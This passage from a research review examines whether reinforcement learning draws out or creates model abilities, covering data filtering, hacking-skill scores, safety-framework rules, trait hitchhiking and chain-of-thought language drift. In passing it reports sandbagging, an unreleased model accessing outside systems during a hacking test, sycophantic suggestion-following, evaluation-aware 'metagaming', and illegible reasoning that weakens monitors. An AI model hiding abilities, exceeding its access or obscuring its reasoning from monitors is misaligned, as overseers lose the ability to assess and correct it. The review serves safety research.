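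Filtering has had mixed results since then. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual tokens, because dangerous passages often appear inside otherwise useful documents. The larger the model, the more this method reduced performance in the removed subject, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), though the largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters. That second paper tests filtering on models trained on protein sequences instead of human language. The AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), concludes that filtering was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

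OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data and cut several biology datasets by about half. When Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had seen the full datasets, they found no clear difference in biology. Halving the text about a subject may leave most of its facts in place, because many appear in more than one document.

### Missing facts and missing procedures

If RL only draws out what a model learned in pretraining, it should not be able to give dangerous abilities to a model that never saw the dangerous material. But if RL can assemble a dangerous skill from harmless parts, removing the dangerous examples may not be enough, and removing the parts would ruin the model for ordinary work. Whether RL can add what was removed probably differs between facts and procedures.

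Suppose a task depends on three obscure facts, and a model that has never seen them guesses each correctly once in a thousand tries. It would get all three right once in a billion attempts, which is too rare for any practical RL run to find. Now suppose another task takes six ordinary steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. It would complete the task about once in 1,400 attempts, so a group of 16 rollouts would contain a success about 1% of the time. RL could find these successes, and training on easier tasks that use the same steps could make them common. If the model's success rate on each step rose to 80%, it would complete the task 26% of the time.

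*Deep Ignorance* is strong evidence about the first kind of task and almost none about the second. Its tests measure factual knowledge, and its attacks gave the model text containing the relevant facts, without any RL. The filtered models could still use dangerous information well when a passage in the prompt contained the answer, so filtering had removed the facts but not the reasoning needed to apply them. Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

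A model with a web browser can look up public facts it hasn't memorised. Browsing was one of the two main sources of gpt-oss's gains in biology. Filtering training data therefore works best for dangerous knowledge that is hard to find or hard to recognise as relevant. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could look up the easy facts without the model.

Hacking depends more on procedures. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same reading and debugging as fixing one, and a computer can check immediately whether an attack worked, so hacking is well suited to RLVR. Much of biology lacks such a check because an experiment may take weeks to produce a result. In several of the experiments on composition, RL failed to combine skills unless earlier training had included some combined examples. Removing complete worked attacks from the earlier training data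 might therefore still help, even if every component remains.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, ran something close to this experiment at full scale. In October 2026 it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new version of its open-weight model K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. The launch post on Kimi's website describes it as K3 with much more post-training, including joint RL across hundreds of kinds of task. During this training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at attacking software. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the RL tasks and in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. For the public version, it removed the material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

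Moonshot then compared the versions on an in-house test. The model receives a program's source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has to build a working attack. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material removed | 81% |
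| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |

When Moonshot removed the material, the model's failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. But the additional training had raised the score by 57 points, and 48 of those points remained. So about five-sixths of the gain in hacking skill didn't depend on that material.

The comparison can't establish that RL built hacking skill out of ordinary programming, because Moonshot did not filter K3's original pretraining data, which surely contained a great deal about software security. RL on programming may have drawn out an ability that K3 already had. The filter may also have missed some relevant material. Sampling K3 hundreds of times on the same tasks would help decide between these explanations. If K3 could solve 80% of them within a few hundred attempts, most of the gain would be sharpening. A stricter test would filter the pretraining data too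 and then repeat the RL, but that would be extremely expensive at this scale.

Late filtering is a weak safeguard under either explanation. Removing material after pretraining leaves both latent ability for RL to elicit and general skills from which RL might rebuild it. Anyone with enough resources could also add security tasks back. The 90.5% score gives a rough idea of what that might achieve, at least for someone with Moonshot's methods and budget.

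Moonshot defends the release by comparing K3.1 Pro with other models, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The company doesn't want an open-weight model to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The jump from K3 also shows how little testing a published model can reveal about models later trained from it. An evaluator who measured 33% on K3 would have needed a margin of nearly 60 points to allow for one more round of training.

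### What the rules require

Developers' safety frameworks and European rules deal with this uncertainty by calling for strong elicitation, a margin below the danger level, or new tests after further training.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most explicit rule on elicitation. It asks developers to guard against sandbagging and to use state-of-the-art techniques, which may include fine-tuning, to match what realistic misusers could achieve. The rule is most effective if RL only elicits abilities the model already has, because a developer can then get close to the model's real limit with enough training and sampling. If RL can create abilities, the same effort measures only what the model can do after that particular training.

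OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, quotes the framework's principle that any one-time elicitation is a lower bound on a model's capabilities. That is correct on either view of RL, but a lower bound doesn't show how much more capable the model might be. For open-weight models, OpenAI goes further in the gpt-oss model card and accepts that testing should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

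Safety margins are meant to cover the gap between the abilities that tests find and those a model could later show. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, allowed release under ordinary protections if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous threshold. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, uses alert thresholds meant to trigger a response before a model can reach a critical level between rounds of tests. The EU code calls for safety margins that allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment.

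All three leave the size of the margin largely to the developer's judgement, and all assume that abilities grow gradually enough for someone to notice in time. That assumption fits a model whose latent abilities RL slowly makes more reliable. It also fits average scores, which the chess formula predicted to within a few points. But a skill that stays near zero for hundreds of training steps and then rises quickly could cross the whole margin between two tests.

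Rules on re-testing rely less on any theory of RL, though the choice of trigger still matters. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The first trigger is based on the assumption that danger follows the overall scale of training. The second covers modest further work on an existing model, which can matter as well. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The current version, 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and centres on Risk Reports, with provisions for their timing and outside review. These reports can take account of either view of RL if they appear more often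 than the models change.

OpenAI gave RL as a reason for testing more often. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more frequently, sometimes without a major new training run, so it added automated tests that it can repeat easily. By August 2026, OpenAI had paused its largest planned RL run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. The company was strengthening its safeguards and preparing a new version of the framework after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a hacking test. The pause makes sense only if RL could make a model more dangerous while it is still inside the company, whether by eliciting abilities or creating them.

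None of these companies can re-test a model that someone else has downloaded and trained. European rules address this by treating some of those people as developers. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. This threshold fits the view that creating a dangerous new ability takes a lot of training, but it suits elicitation poorly, because elicitation can take very little. The attacks on the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the models' pretraining, and in the sandbagging game a single demonstration recovered everything that Cedar had been hiding.

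## Effects on a model's traits and on readable reasoning

RL can change a model's traits, such as how readily it agrees with a user, even if the reward doesn't take them into account. Developers who re-test a model after RL mostly look for new skills. If RL only amplifies what the starting model already does occasionally, overseers can look for bad traits before RL begins. If RL creates new behavior, they have to notice it during or after training, often by reading the model's reasoning, which RL may make harder to read.

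Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), co-written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers want to replace mostly qualitative arguments about how traits spread with measurements that others can compare and test. They checked the framework on different RL pipelines and models. Developers who know which pressure makes a misaligned trait more common could change that pressure instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

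### Traits that spread without a reward

A month earlier, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, approached the same question through the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait:

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here s is an answer's score for the trait, for example 1 if the answer flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level is the model's average score. The weight ω is an answer's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Cov(ω, s) is the covariance of ω and s, which is positive if answers that show the trait tend to become more likely.

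In the last term, E is the average over the old model's answers, and Δs is the change in an answer's score. This term matters for traits that researchers measure in a model's activations, because training can change the activations. The term is zero for traits visible in the text, since a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

For example, if a model is right half the time, an update might multiply the probability of every right answer by 1.2 and of every wrong answer by 0.8. If a habit appears in 2% of the answers, and 80% of those are right, the average ω of answers with the habit is 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.12. The covariance is then 0.02 × 1.12 − 0.02 = 0.0024, so the habit spreads from 2% of answers to 2.24%. If only 40% of the answers with the habit were right, it would shrink to 1.92%. The reward doesn't depend on the habit, which spreads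 or shrinks only because of how often the answers containing it are right. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

They tested the equation on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions with a single letter. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on correctness. Across runs, the share of correct suggestions ranged from 10% to 90%. When at least half the suggestions were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The sum of the estimated covariances closely matched the measured change.

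Following suggestions was itself a way to earn reward here. With four options, a guess is right 25% of the time, so a model that can't do the sums would double its score by copying suggestions that are right half the time. In a separate simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the researchers gave the answers a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait still spread when it tended to occur in good answers, but it could not spread if no answer had it.

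The close match is unsurprising, because the equation follows from the definitions of its terms, and researchers calculate ω by comparing the model before and after each update. They can use the equation to explain a change, but can't use it to predict one unless they know in advance which answers training will favour. The equation holds for models of any size, but ω is harder to estimate when answers are long. If an update raised the probability of every token in a 10,000-token answer by 0.1%, the answer's probability would rise about 22,000-fold. A few answers could then dominate the estimate.

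Unrewarded habits also grow in more practical settings. *MiRL* (2026) covers agents that work in a computer terminal and sometimes make the mistake of printing a binary file as if it were text. After RL that rewarded only the task's outcome, the rate of this mistake rose from 4.1% to 21.9%, while training aimed at specific mistakes kept it at about 5%. The test used only 20 starting situations for each kind of mistake, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Whether a habit appears to grow can also depend on which language model judges it. By one model's count, the agent became less likely to retry a failed step without fixing the cause, but by another's it became more likely.

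A trait can also become more common because it suits more of the training problems. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues changed the mix of problems in their eleven-element number system, the share of answers that used forward reasoning closely matched the share of problems suited to it. They suggest the same process could explain why RL makes models backtrack more, a habit DeepSeek had described as emerging during training. If so, how often a model backtracks would partly reflect which problems were in its training set.

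### Rare habits and small samples

In November 2026, researchers reported that ordinary RL could make a behaviour common even if it had appeared in at most 0.2% of answers beforehand. Repeated selection can do this quickly. If each update raises the odds of a habit by 12%, roughly as in the example above, a habit found in 0.2% of answers would reach half of them after about 55 updates, and one that started ten times rarer would need only about 20 more. This assumes that the habit keeps its advantage and appears often enough in training to earn rewards.

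*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* classes such a jump as amplification, though it can look like the creation of a new behaviour, because the model already had a small probability of producing the behaviour. In the paper's analysis, a rare behaviour overtakes a common one once its higher reward outweighs its lower initial probability.

If a habit appears in 0.2% of a model's answers before RL, an evaluator who reads 100 answers has about an 82% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, the evaluator needs about 1,500 answers. A single example doesn't show whether the habit will spread during RL. To predict that, evaluators need to know whether answers with the habit get higher rewards than the others. A developer can check this during training, because an RL run produces many thousands of scored rollouts. If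 a suspicious habit is more common among rewarded rollouts than unrewarded ones, the developer can notice it before it becomes frequent. An outside evaluator who sees only the starting model doesn't have those scores.

Some habits are too rare for RL to strengthen. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models play a game in which a key usually works, but sometimes the rule changes and they have to switch to a hammer. When the rule changed 5% of the time, RL improved the timing of the switch. The probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when switching was still premature, and rose from 56% to 77% after two failures, when switching had become the better choice.

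The researchers then made the switch rarer in pretraining. When it was most frequent, 21 of 30 RL runs learned it. At a lower frequency 10 of 30 did, and below that none did. RL kept rewarding the key, which usually worked, and cut the models' small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The same algorithm can therefore strengthen or weaken a rare habit, depending on whether training samples it often enough in the situations where it helps.

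The range of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn a reward. In this toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer than the alternatives and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. One plausible reason is that a general habit of working out what earns a reward helps on every task, while a habit suited to one task isn't reinforced by the others. Nobody can yet use this result to work out how much diversity would be enough in a real model.

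### Proofs about language drift

Developers can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, or having another model read it, for signs of cheating or harmful plans. This works only if the words mean what they appear to mean. The independent evaluator METR found passages in GPT-5's reasoning that included "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", which mean nothing to a human reader.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, argue that language drift arises when RL cannot draw a solution out of the base model. If the base model can already solve a task, RL can strengthen solutions written in ordinary language. But if the model has to discover a new way to solve it, the search may also produce new ways of writing, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

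They define drift as the average, over prompts x, of

the sum of P(z, y | x) × ln(P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)) over all z and y

P is the probability of reasoning z and answer y in human language, and π is the model's probability for the same text. Drift grows when a model stops producing text that people would write, but it is much less sensitive to strange text the model adds. A model that wrote as people do half the time and gibberish the other half would have a drift of only ln 2, or about 0.69.

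The proofs assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has some probability, both in human language and under the models. They also assume that SFT never makes a model worse at predicting its examples, and that RL never lowers its expected reward. Sullivan and Koller derive three results:

- RLVR sets no limit on drift, because a model's reasoning can become ever stranger without reducing its reward.
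- SFT does set a limit, because a model that drifted too far would get worse at predicting the examples. How high the limit is depends on the examples and the starting model.
- Whatever limit a developer sets on drift, a higher limit would allow a higher reward.

The result about RLVR concerns what the reward permits, but a real training run may end up far from that. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this and cite research showing that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model.

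The third result doesn't show that developers must choose between readable reasoning and performance, though it seems to, because the proof depends on wrong answers. A model that earns the highest possible reward never gives a wrong answer. People sometimes do, so by this definition the model has infinite drift, however plainly it reasons. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, and a model gets it right 99.99% of the time but writes both right and wrong solutions exactly as people do. Its drift is about 0.6. Each further tenfold cut in its error rate adds about 0.23, even if it explains right answers the same way as before.

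Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on a task people can't solve, human-like reasoning would lead to wrong answers, so a model that attached right answers to such reasoning would be using the words in a new sense. But the model could also write a correct solution in plain language that people would rarely produce, and the proof's assumptions give such a solution a nonzero probability. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that readable reasoning reduces performance, and Sullivan and Koller did not test that claim experimentally.

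DeepSeek's experience is more direct evidence of a trade-off. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and penalizing this made the reasoning easier to read but lowered performance. But bilingual people also mix languages, so the mixing may not be the kind of drift the proofs describe.

### Three small models on word problems

To test their explanation, Sullivan and Koller trained three base models on GSM8K, the school-level word problems, using either SFT or a variant of GRPO, with five random seeds for each. They could not measure drift directly, because nobody can calculate the probability of every text in human language, so they measured how well other models could follow the trained models' reasoning.

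They cut off each chain of thought at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models then read each fragment, without the question, and guessed the answer that the original model went on to give. A guess counted as right if it matched that answer, even when the answer was wrong. In the table, a negative number means the reasoning was harder for the readers to follow after RL than after SFT. These numbers are areas between two curves, so they show the direction and relative size of the difference. The second comparison uses checkpoints with similar accuracy.

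| | Right before training (%) | Right after RL (%) | Right after SFT (%) | Readability, RL minus SFT | Same, at similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 23 | 32 | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3 | 12 | 24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 79 | 63 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The scores before training include cases where a model solved the problem but then went on to invent and answer more questions. About two-thirds of Qwen's improvement under the stricter scoring used in training came from learning to stop. Sullivan and Koller therefore count Qwen's gain mainly as sharpening, and the gains of Llama and Gemma as new behaviour. This fits their explanation, since only Llama and Gemma became harder to read under RL than under SFT.

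However, the researchers did not sample the base models repeatedly, so the low scores don't show that the models were unable to solve the task. GSM8K was not new to Llama by the standard of the Manufactoria puzzles. The study also used only one task, so novelty varied only with the model, and Qwen differs from the other two in many ways besides its starting score.

The comparison with SFT may also overstate how much RL changed the models' language. SFT taught the models to imitate worked solutions written for people, which may have made their reasoning unusually easy to follow, and the researchers did not report how readable the base models were. The printed examples are mild. After RL, a Llama model called the price of grooming a dog "the cost of the dog" and wrote "2 − 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25, both of which a person can still follow.

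The researchers also had models read reasoning from other models that had gone through the same training with a different seed. Llama and Gemma models interpreted this reasoning less well after RL than after SFT, while Qwen models interpreted it better. Separate runs of the same training had apparently produced different habits. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained the same way will correctly interpret reasoning that people find hard to read.

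### Monitoring larger models

The small models produced nothing as strange as the passages from GPT-5. According to Sullivan and Koller, Jose found in 2025 that frontier reasoning models sometimes wrote illegible passages, and that removing these considerably reduced performance. The passages were apparently useful to the models, so a monitor that skips them may miss part of how a model reached its answer. Panfilov and colleagues also found illegible text in frontier models' reasoning in 2026. The problem therefore occurs in frontier models as well as small ones, but these findings don't show how common it is in current models or whether new kinds of task cause it.

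Prolonged training on a familiar problem can evidently damage readability too, so unfamiliar tasks are probably not the only cause. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on the sail problem alone, its solutions to that problem became gibberish long after it had mastered the problem, but its solutions to other problems did not. A monitor that checks only ordinary test questions could miss this damage.

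Even clearly worded reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI observed that by the end of an RL run aimed at capabilities, the model engaged in elaborate "metagaming" in some scenarios, reasoning about how its answers would be evaluated. The researchers then struggled to answer simple questions, such as whether the model believed it was in training or in an alignment evaluation. A model might correctly recognise an alignment test that rewards refusing dangerous instructions, yet wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. A reader could understand each sentence of that reasoning and still not know how the model would behave when it didn't expect a test.
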